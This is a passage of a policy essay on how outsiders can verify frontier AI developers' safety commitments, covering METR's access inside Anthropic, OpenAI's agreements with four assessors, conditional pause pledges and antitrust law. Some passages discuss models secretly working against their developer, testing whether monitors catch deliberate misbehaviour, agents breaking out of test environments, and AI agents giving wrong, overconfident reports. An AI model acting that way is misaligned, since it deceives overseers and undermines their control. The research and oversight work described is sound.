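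| Continuous access | Claims that the developer always follows a safety practice, when it does so only during inspections | Claims about chips or work on systems that the assessor can't see |

A signature adds no evidence, only a reason for executives to check the figures before they sign.

Reading internal documents can reveal much more. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but it was more reassuring than the private one. METR concluded that the public report "overall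 understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Reading both documents couldn't establish whether Anthropic's estimate was right.

An assessor can also find that a developer's argument does not support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing.

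Testing a supplied model lets assessors answer only narrower questions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of remote access, and did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies. If a developer changes a model's safeguards late, assessors may be unable to check even a claim about the model itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, but that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version.

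In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier developers, proposed a scale of four assurance levels. They run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. AVERI's levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas the five stages describe what the assessor receives. A signed self-report falls below AVERI's scale because no outsider has checked anything. The top level requires continuous access, but that access is not enough by itself, since an assessor based at the company could still be deceived.

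The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that access to a developer's internal records does not guarantee confidence in the findings. The three investigators saw such records at OpenAI but had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

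### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, is the most detailed public example of access to a developer's data and staff. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it down. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

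Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for. Zvi quotes METR's list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- past data on the efficiency of algorithms and the strength of models after pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- the compute used for different kinds of training;
- staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helps;
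- about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that left out particularly sensitive ones.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two of its leading experts on measuring acceleration also met METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help probably made it possible for METR to finish in eleven weeks, but METR then depended partly on the company to find and prepare the evidence.

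The internal data included models that outsiders had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

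The result depended heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff said that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of working alone.

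In informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

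A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applied the evidence to the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public risk report would have had little reason to suspect they had crossed it.

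### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and say whether findings depended on the missing parts. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

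METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Someone who fully trusts METR's honesty might still have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a road map for going faster. This is a serious reason, but Anthropic decided what to hide, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether it hid more than it needed to.

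Readers can still test what is public. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's public graph in several ways. A single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the scores quite well. The difference matters because a jump may happen only once, while a steeper trend keeps adding to the lead. Knowing how much compute went into each model might help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic has not published that.

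There is some reason to trust METR's judgement here, because the evidence apparently changed its team's minds. According to Zvi, they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Before the assessment ended, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had objected to relying on this kind of judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support the auditing people are discussing, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Her objection applies much less to a total of GPU-hours, which an auditor can certify without publishing the logs, provided everyone knows how to count them. There is no settled method for judging whether a model might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence as well as the verdict.

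### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi quotes their terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, while a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring awaits an agreed scope |
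| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only in-house |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine the company, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims partly answer Cotra because each is specific enough for evidence to contradict it.

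Apollo's publication rules are also unusually explicit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish that without OpenAI's confirmation. If it doesn't have those records and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it makes staff interviews much less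 useful where Apollo lacks the matching data.

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

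OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It says assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, saved copies of models and training data. OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, whose auditor clause sets no standard of access.

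Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that an independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. That seems too strong, since a study of one training run needs different records from a study of alignment tests. thezvi makes the better objection that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could finish their work successfully without learning whether OpenAI had kept a promise about compute or internal use.

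The critics also point to three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three now argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, writes that in his last week he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

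The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. Whether or not they were, they could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, particularly when the company knows who has spoken to whom. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, which would reduce this problem.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to Altman's promise. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

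Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could affect checks on a training compute limit. If the exclusion covers the number of parameters each token passes through, METR could not estimate the compute from the model's design and would have to rely on the number of chips used and the hours they ran.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

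An assessor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free use of their models, some of it for its own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence is less clear. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

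Developers still choose their own assessors. An assessor that has published harsh findings may wonder whether the developer will invite it back, even if no money is involved. The more organisations are qualified to do the work, the easier it is for a developer to pick a lenient one, unless someone else chooses the assessor.

Rights to publish vary even for the same assessor. METR's work in 2026 included the following:

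| Work | What METR could see | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model, its unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it, as METR disclosed |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | The model and other information | Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the result |
| Review of a chapter on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
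| Assessment of research acceleration (November) | Internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Embedded team (from October) | Internal systems, continuously | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly, but has no veto |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic used its powers over their October review only to suggest minor changes. In November it had less power over METR's conclusions but removed most of the important evidence, probably because a team with deeper access learns more that a company has good reason to keep secret. Giving assessors more access can therefore improve the conclusions the public gets while reducing how much of the supporting evidence it sees.

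A government office or another assessor could reduce that problem by reading the full report under the same confidentiality rules and publishing only whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi wants Congress to see METR's full report.

Anthropic is setting out explicit tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access after its current review. This is a form of staged verification, but Anthropic decides when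 the next stage begins.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 makes part of the self-report a legal duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that describes how far outside evaluators were involved. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models in-house. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

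SB 53 lets developers redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so a company can comply without letting any outsider test its claims.

Illinois adds an audit requirement, but only from 2028, which is too late for any promise about 2027. California's registry of auditors could help outsiders identify qualified ones. The registry would do more for independence if an official assigned auditors from it, because a developer that picks its own can choose the one it expects to be most lenient.

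Courts can also obtain records that a developer would not give an assessor. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro, the attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case could force the company to hand over internal documents, but probably long after the incidents.

### When to move to the next stage

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for deeper checking, because nobody has to admit that something is wrong before it begins. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors regular assessments of a whole company over assessments of single models at release. Checks tied to releases would miss models that a company uses only in-house, such as the three that Anthropic finished between July and October.

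Some events should bring the next stage forward:

- If a public claim is clearly more reassuring than the internal document behind it, the assessor gets the underlying data. Anthropic's two versions of the "factor of 2" would have qualified.
- If a test on a supplied model gives no usable result, as with METR's time horizon for Sol, the assessor gets the training records and the right to interview the staff who built the model.
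- If a model may have crossed one of the developer's own warning thresholds, or agents have broken out of a test environment, the assessor gets continuous access for a fixed period.

The assessor should be able to declare that one of these events has happened, because otherwise a developer could avoid deeper checks by disputing every discrepancy. But unlimited discretion for the assessor would deter developers from joining, so the agreement should name the events in advance and let a third party settle disputes within days.

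Developers will still refuse some requests, and a refusal is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it may seem. Honest developers have many reasons to refuse a request for all their training records, for example. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has broken a promise. If 90% of developers that had broken it would refuse access, and half of those that had kept it would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability only to about 17%.

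An outsider learns more when a developer refuses a narrower request. If the assessor asks to see one log on the company's premises and promises to publish only a yes or no, perhaps only 10% of honest developers would refuse. A refusal would raise the probability to 50%. Assessors should therefore offer the least intrusive check that would settle the question, and publish the offer if the developer turns it down.

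Even then, the outsider can conclude only that the developer hasn't shown that it kept the promise. That is enough if the agreement puts the burden of proof on the developer, so that a refusal counts as a failure to demonstrate compliance. Assessors should also publish how many requests they made and how many the developer refused. If OpenAI routinely declined every attestation, Apollo's readers would learn almost nothing about the claim in question from one more refusal.

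## Commitments that depend on a trigger or on what rivals do

A conditional commitment is a promise to act, or to refrain from acting, once a stated condition holds. The burden of proof matters even more for these commitments, because the parties first have to agree that the condition has been met. A conditional commitment has four parts of its own: the trigger, the action required, the party that declares that the trigger has been met, and the condition for release, which lets the developer resume what it was doing.

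Developers' safety policies already contain many of these promises, usually called if-then commitments. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer promises to strengthen its security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains, such a promise settles who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. But this example has only two of the four parts, because it doesn't specify who decides whether the help is meaningful or what would let the developer relax the measures.

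Three invented promises show the main kinds of trigger:

| Kind | Trigger | Action due | Who declares it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours | Train nothing more capable | An outside assessor | The assessor confirms that new safeguards work |
| Missing safeguards | Some of the company's AI agents are still unmonitored on March 31 | Start no training run above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluators based at the company | The evaluators find every agent monitored |
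| Rivals' conduct | Three named rivals each publish an audited capability share below 20% | Keep the company's own share below 20% | The rivals' auditors | A rival's audited share rises above 20% |

The second promise does not require a measure of capability, so evaluators inside the company could check its trigger now. Only the third has a trigger that the developer does not control.

Lifland contrasts conditional pacing with unconditional pacing, such as a 10% cap on AI research compute that applies throughout. Under conditional pacing, a company may have to slow down while another doesn't, or slow down one week and not the next. He also describes "quasi-conditional" pacing, in which the parties adjust the limit as they go, in response to observations they didn't specify beforehand. An outsider could hardly ever show that a party had broken such a commitment.

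A conditional commitment still requires measuring compute, because someone has to verify that training stops when the trigger condition is met. Auditors therefore need to be in place beforehand.

Lifting a halt on AI development can be harder to arrange than the halt itself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes halting progress ("red-lighting") from approving further steps ("green-lighting"). He expects an international body to have trouble green-lighting new steps unless countries share algorithms and other secrets with it. Companies would face a similar problem, because an auditor can confirm a stop from job logs, but whoever approves a restart has to understand the new model and its safeguards.

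### Why someone who expects no danger might agree

People disagree widely about how dangerous automated AI research will be. The case for conditions is that they can agree on a rule anyway:

1. The parties disagree about whether a danger will arise, but agree on what to do if it does.
2. The trigger fires if the danger arises, and not otherwise.
3. Until it fires, the commitment costs almost nothing.
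4. A party that expects no danger therefore expects to pay almost nothing, and a party that expects danger expects protection. Both have a reason to sign.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the first policies of this kind, hoped in 2023 that conditional pausing would attract a much broader consensus than an immediate pause. The think tank IFP defines pacing as conditional too. If automated AI research passes a risk threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into serving customers.

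The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would have a similar effect without a formal trigger. Companies would do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Someone who doubts that AI will improve quickly might accept this rule, because they would expect a nine-month-old model to be nearly as good as a new one.

The second premise is the weakest, because most triggers measure capability rather than danger. Someone who expects 24-hour time horizons next spring, and expects them to be harmless, also expects to bear the full burden of the first promise in the table. The argument therefore persuades people who doubt that the capability is coming, but has little force for those who doubt that it is dangerous.

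A trigger could be based on risk instead. If governments could run it well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work. A company might have to keep the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control from its work below 1% a month. This trigger would track the danger more directly, but it would depend on the assessors' judgement. The group concedes that bias in a risk assessment is harder to prove than a breach of a compute cap.

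It also warns that a plan to wait for a trigger may fail, because the government could change its mind or developers could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached the first. If time horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, an eight-month argument about whether a model has reached 24 hours would end with models at about 96 hours.

### A 24-hour trigger and a range of 5 to 40 hours

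Consider a developer that promises to pause training for three months once a model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours. An assessor tests its latest model and estimates 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40, which is close to METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual scoring. Whether the developer must pause depends on the rule of evidence:

- **The central estimate counts.** The model is at 12 hours, so no pause is due.
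- **The upper bound counts.** The model could be at 40 hours, so the pause is due.
- **The developer must prove that the model is below 24 hours.** The pause is due until the developer produces better evidence, and it is also due if no test gives a usable result.

The next table shows how often the first two rules would trigger a pause if, on a logarithmic scale, estimates scatter around the true value as widely as the upper half of the assessor's range suggests.

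| True time horizon | Pause if the central estimate counts | Pause if the upper bound counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1% | 38% |
| 12 hours | 13% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 98% |
| 48 hours | 87% | Over 99% |

Even a sceptic who is certain that models will stay at 12 hours should expect false alarms, which would delay each model by an average of about 12 days under the first rule and more than ten weeks under the second. The first rule also doesn't fully protect someone who fears capable models, because it misses about one in eight models at 48 hours. When measurement is this poor, people who disagree about risk will disagree instead about which rule of evidence to use.

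With a range this wide, the upper bound passes 24 hours when the central estimate reaches about 7 hours. If the estimate doubles every four months, the pause would start about seven months before the estimate reached the 24-hour limit.

Under the third rule, a developer can shorten a false alarm by paying for better tests. To show that a model estimated at 12 hours is below 24 hours, the developer needs an upper bound no more than twice the estimate, instead of 3.3 times. If the error comes only from having too few tasks, about three times as many would usually be enough. But writing long tasks and timing people on them can take months, and training would stop in the meantime. More tasks also won't help if the testers disagree about how to score cheating.

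The third rule still gives developers the best incentives. If only the central estimate counts, a developer at 12 hours has no reason to run a more precise test, which might raise the figure. If the upper bound counts, the developer has a reason to run one, but a test that fails completely produces no upper bound and so doesn't trigger a pause. Under the third rule, the developer has to prove its case, so it benefits from more precise tests and is worse off if a test fails. It should also have to register its tests in advance.

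More burdensome actions should require stronger evidence. If the range is taken to describe where the model's true horizon probably lies, there is about a 13% chance that the horizon exceeds 24 hours. Pausing is then worthwhile only if missing such a model would be at least about seven times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. Extra monitoring is much less burdensome, so an agreement could require it as soon as the upper bound passes 24 hours, and require a pause only when the central estimate does.

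Anthropic took an easy precaution of this kind in February 2026. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

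### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The threshold for entry-level research work came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge combined a capability trigger with a missing-safeguards trigger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

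Outsiders would have struggled to tell when the trigger had been met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had defined its highest threshold for automated research quite precisely but hadn't said how it would measure this. None of the policy's other capability thresholds had numbers, and Anthropic itself decided whether the trigger had been met.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

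Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in his essay *responsible scaling policy v3*. There is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that risk is low nor convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its risks was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone in this zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. The old policy would also probably have required Anthropic to protect models from state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

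Anthropic's decision in May 2025 followed the third rule of evidence, under which a developer must act unless it can show that the risk is low. The decision also shows the drawback of that rule, since Anthropic spent heavily on safeguards and testing without learning whether the risk was in fact low.

Anthropic now promises some fairly modest safeguards regardless of what others do. It will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, according to Williams and Freund. The change is smaller than it appears, because the old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, so the commitment to pause already depended partly on rivals.

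Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe otherwise. In the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter also argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause always depended only on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea. Another commenter writes that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi lists a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those abandoned.

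Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted such policies to push companies to build safeguards, and to give governments tested practices to turn into law. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons.

Karnofsky's example is good evidence that a pledge can work as an internal deadline even if the company can revise it. But the critics are right that outsiders couldn't rely on the pledge to restrain Anthropic, because Anthropic defined the trigger, decided whether it had been met and could rewrite the policy. Its log lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026. A notice period would have made the pledge much stronger. If changes had applied only to models whose training began at least six months later, Anthropic could not have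 changed the rule for a model already close to a threshold.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that the company mostly reports on itself and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Even the new threshold for automated research was ambiguous. Compressing two years of AI progress into one could mean doubling either the growth in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. The two meanings differ greatly because progress speeds up much less than productivity does.

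### OpenAI's limit until monitoring improves

Anthropic's old pledge let development continue until a trigger fired. In his post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki instead proposes common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that would apply from the start and hold until monitoring reached "a certain concrete milestone". His only example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

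He wants an industry standard to specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, but doesn't say who would write the standard or certify that developers have met it. "The development of a successor" could mean a research prototype, a tool that works on one company's models, or a system that every developer uses. A company waiting to pass the limit would prefer the first meaning.

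That company shouldn't certify its own monitor. A committee of developers would have conflicts of interest too, because companies close to the limit would gain from a lenient test and companies further behind would gain from a strict one. Developers could instead agree on the test in advance and let an outside assessor run it. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors too, but a fixed test would make that harder.

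The assessor might instruct a model to misbehave in ways the monitor's designers haven't seen, and count how often the monitor detects it. The monitor would have to catch 299 attempts in a row to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such attempts. Even a perfect score would apply only to attempts of similar difficulty, and a monitor that works on a model with a loss of 0.76 might fail on one with a loss of 0.69. The assessor should therefore use a model close to the limit, and repeat the test before developers cross the next limit.

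If nobody reaches the milestone, the limit becomes an indefinite ban on better pretraining, and the pressure to approve a weak monitor will grow. An expiry date would relieve that pressure, but developers could then wait for the limit to expire.

### Promises that wait for rivals

A developer might be willing to slow down only if its competitors do the same. The AI Futures Project compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the companies all trusted the same risk assessments, they could reduce the risk step by step, each responding to the others. The group calls this arrangement very fragile, because if one company broke away, the others could start racing again too.

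Whether companies gain by holding back depends heavily on how quickly they notice a rival's cheating. In a simple model, each company gets 3 points for every quarter in which they all hold back and 1 point for every quarter in which they all race. A company that races secretly while the others hold back gets 5 points a quarter until they notice, and after that everyone races for good. If there is a 20% chance each quarter that the whole contest ends, holding back earns more points on average if the others notice within three quarters, but cheating earns more if they take four. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why seeing rivals' compliance helps only if cheating is detected soon enough to make it unattractive.

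An agreement between companies can also break down without anyone cheating. Two developers might each promise to keep capability research below 20% of compute as long as the other does. The first counts alignment training as capability research and stays just under 20% in total. The second doesn't count it, so it reports 18% while spending another 6% on alignment training. By the first company's count, its rival is at 24%, so it speeds up its own capability research. The second believes that it kept its word and that the first broke the agreement, so it speeds up too.

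An auditor could prevent this by calculating each company's share both ways and allowing a response only if a company is over the limit under both calculations. The drawback is that either company could then do as much alignment training as it liked.

Random errors are also a reason not to respond immediately. If four developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing an audit every quarter, there is only a 44% chance that they all get through a year without a false accusation. An agreement should therefore require an investigation before anyone responds, and keep any response proportionate to the breach.

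Anthropic's current policy also contains a promise that depends on rivals but leads to more safeguards instead of fewer. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Anthropic judges the evidence and the cost, so outsiders could check this promise only if they knew the details of both companies' safeguards.

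### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A reciprocal pledge makes sense for each company because it applies only if rivals also hold back, but that condition makes it legally risky. The pledge sounds a lot like an agreement between competitors, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. A bare agreement to restrict output is automatically illegal, and a safety justification is unlikely to make it legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits against its harms. The firm expects the court's choice of approach to decide whether a pacing agreement is legal.

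Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the companies' public support for Amodei's essay on September 12 as the core of an illegal deal. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Public support for a proposal with no limit and no date seems weak evidence of an agreement. A signed pledge with a number and a clause about rivals would be much stronger evidence.

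Specialists disagree about how courts would judge a real pacing agreement. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down instead of joint safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them as necessary parts of a wider collaboration.

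Carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. This case suggests that a shared safety standard should be a minimum that any company is free to exceed.

Companies and lawyers have suggested several legal routes:

- **Government permission.** Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver, and Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that the heads of three rival developers endorsed variations of the idea within hours. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration's phrase for the request implies that they want protection from competitors, so a waiver looks unlikely for now.
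- **Joint safety research with separate timetables.** Holland & Knight think this would look very different to a court from a collective slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives it partial protection. But companies that set their own timetables have no assurance that the others will slow down.
- **Legislation.** If Congress set the limit, companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with each other.
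- **Separate pledges.** Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Of these routes, only separate pledges could provide limits soon. Each developer would publish its own limit and its audited results, and reserve the right to revise the limit if the others' published figures rose. This carries less legal risk than a joint agreement, but a plaintiff could still call an explicit condition about rivals an invitation to collude. The companies could at least avoid exchanging sensitive data if the auditor published only whether each had stayed within its limit.

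## Whether to commit before the definitions are agreed

An auditor who reports only whether each company stayed within its limit still needs to know what the limit covers. Developers haven't agreed on that, and they have little reason to until a commitment depends on it.

The parties also lack the data that would help them agree, for the same reason. To decide whether alignment training should count as capability research, they would want to know how much compute each company spends on it. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026, in which the company says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic would have to sort its computing jobs into categories before anyone could tell how a definition would affect it, and a company that has made no commitment has little reason to do that much work.

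Developers sometimes release data without a commitment. A serious proposal to limit pretraining loss was enough to get OpenAI and Anthropic to publish figures on it while they were still arguing about the limit. But each company chose figures that supported its side.

### Reasons to commit first

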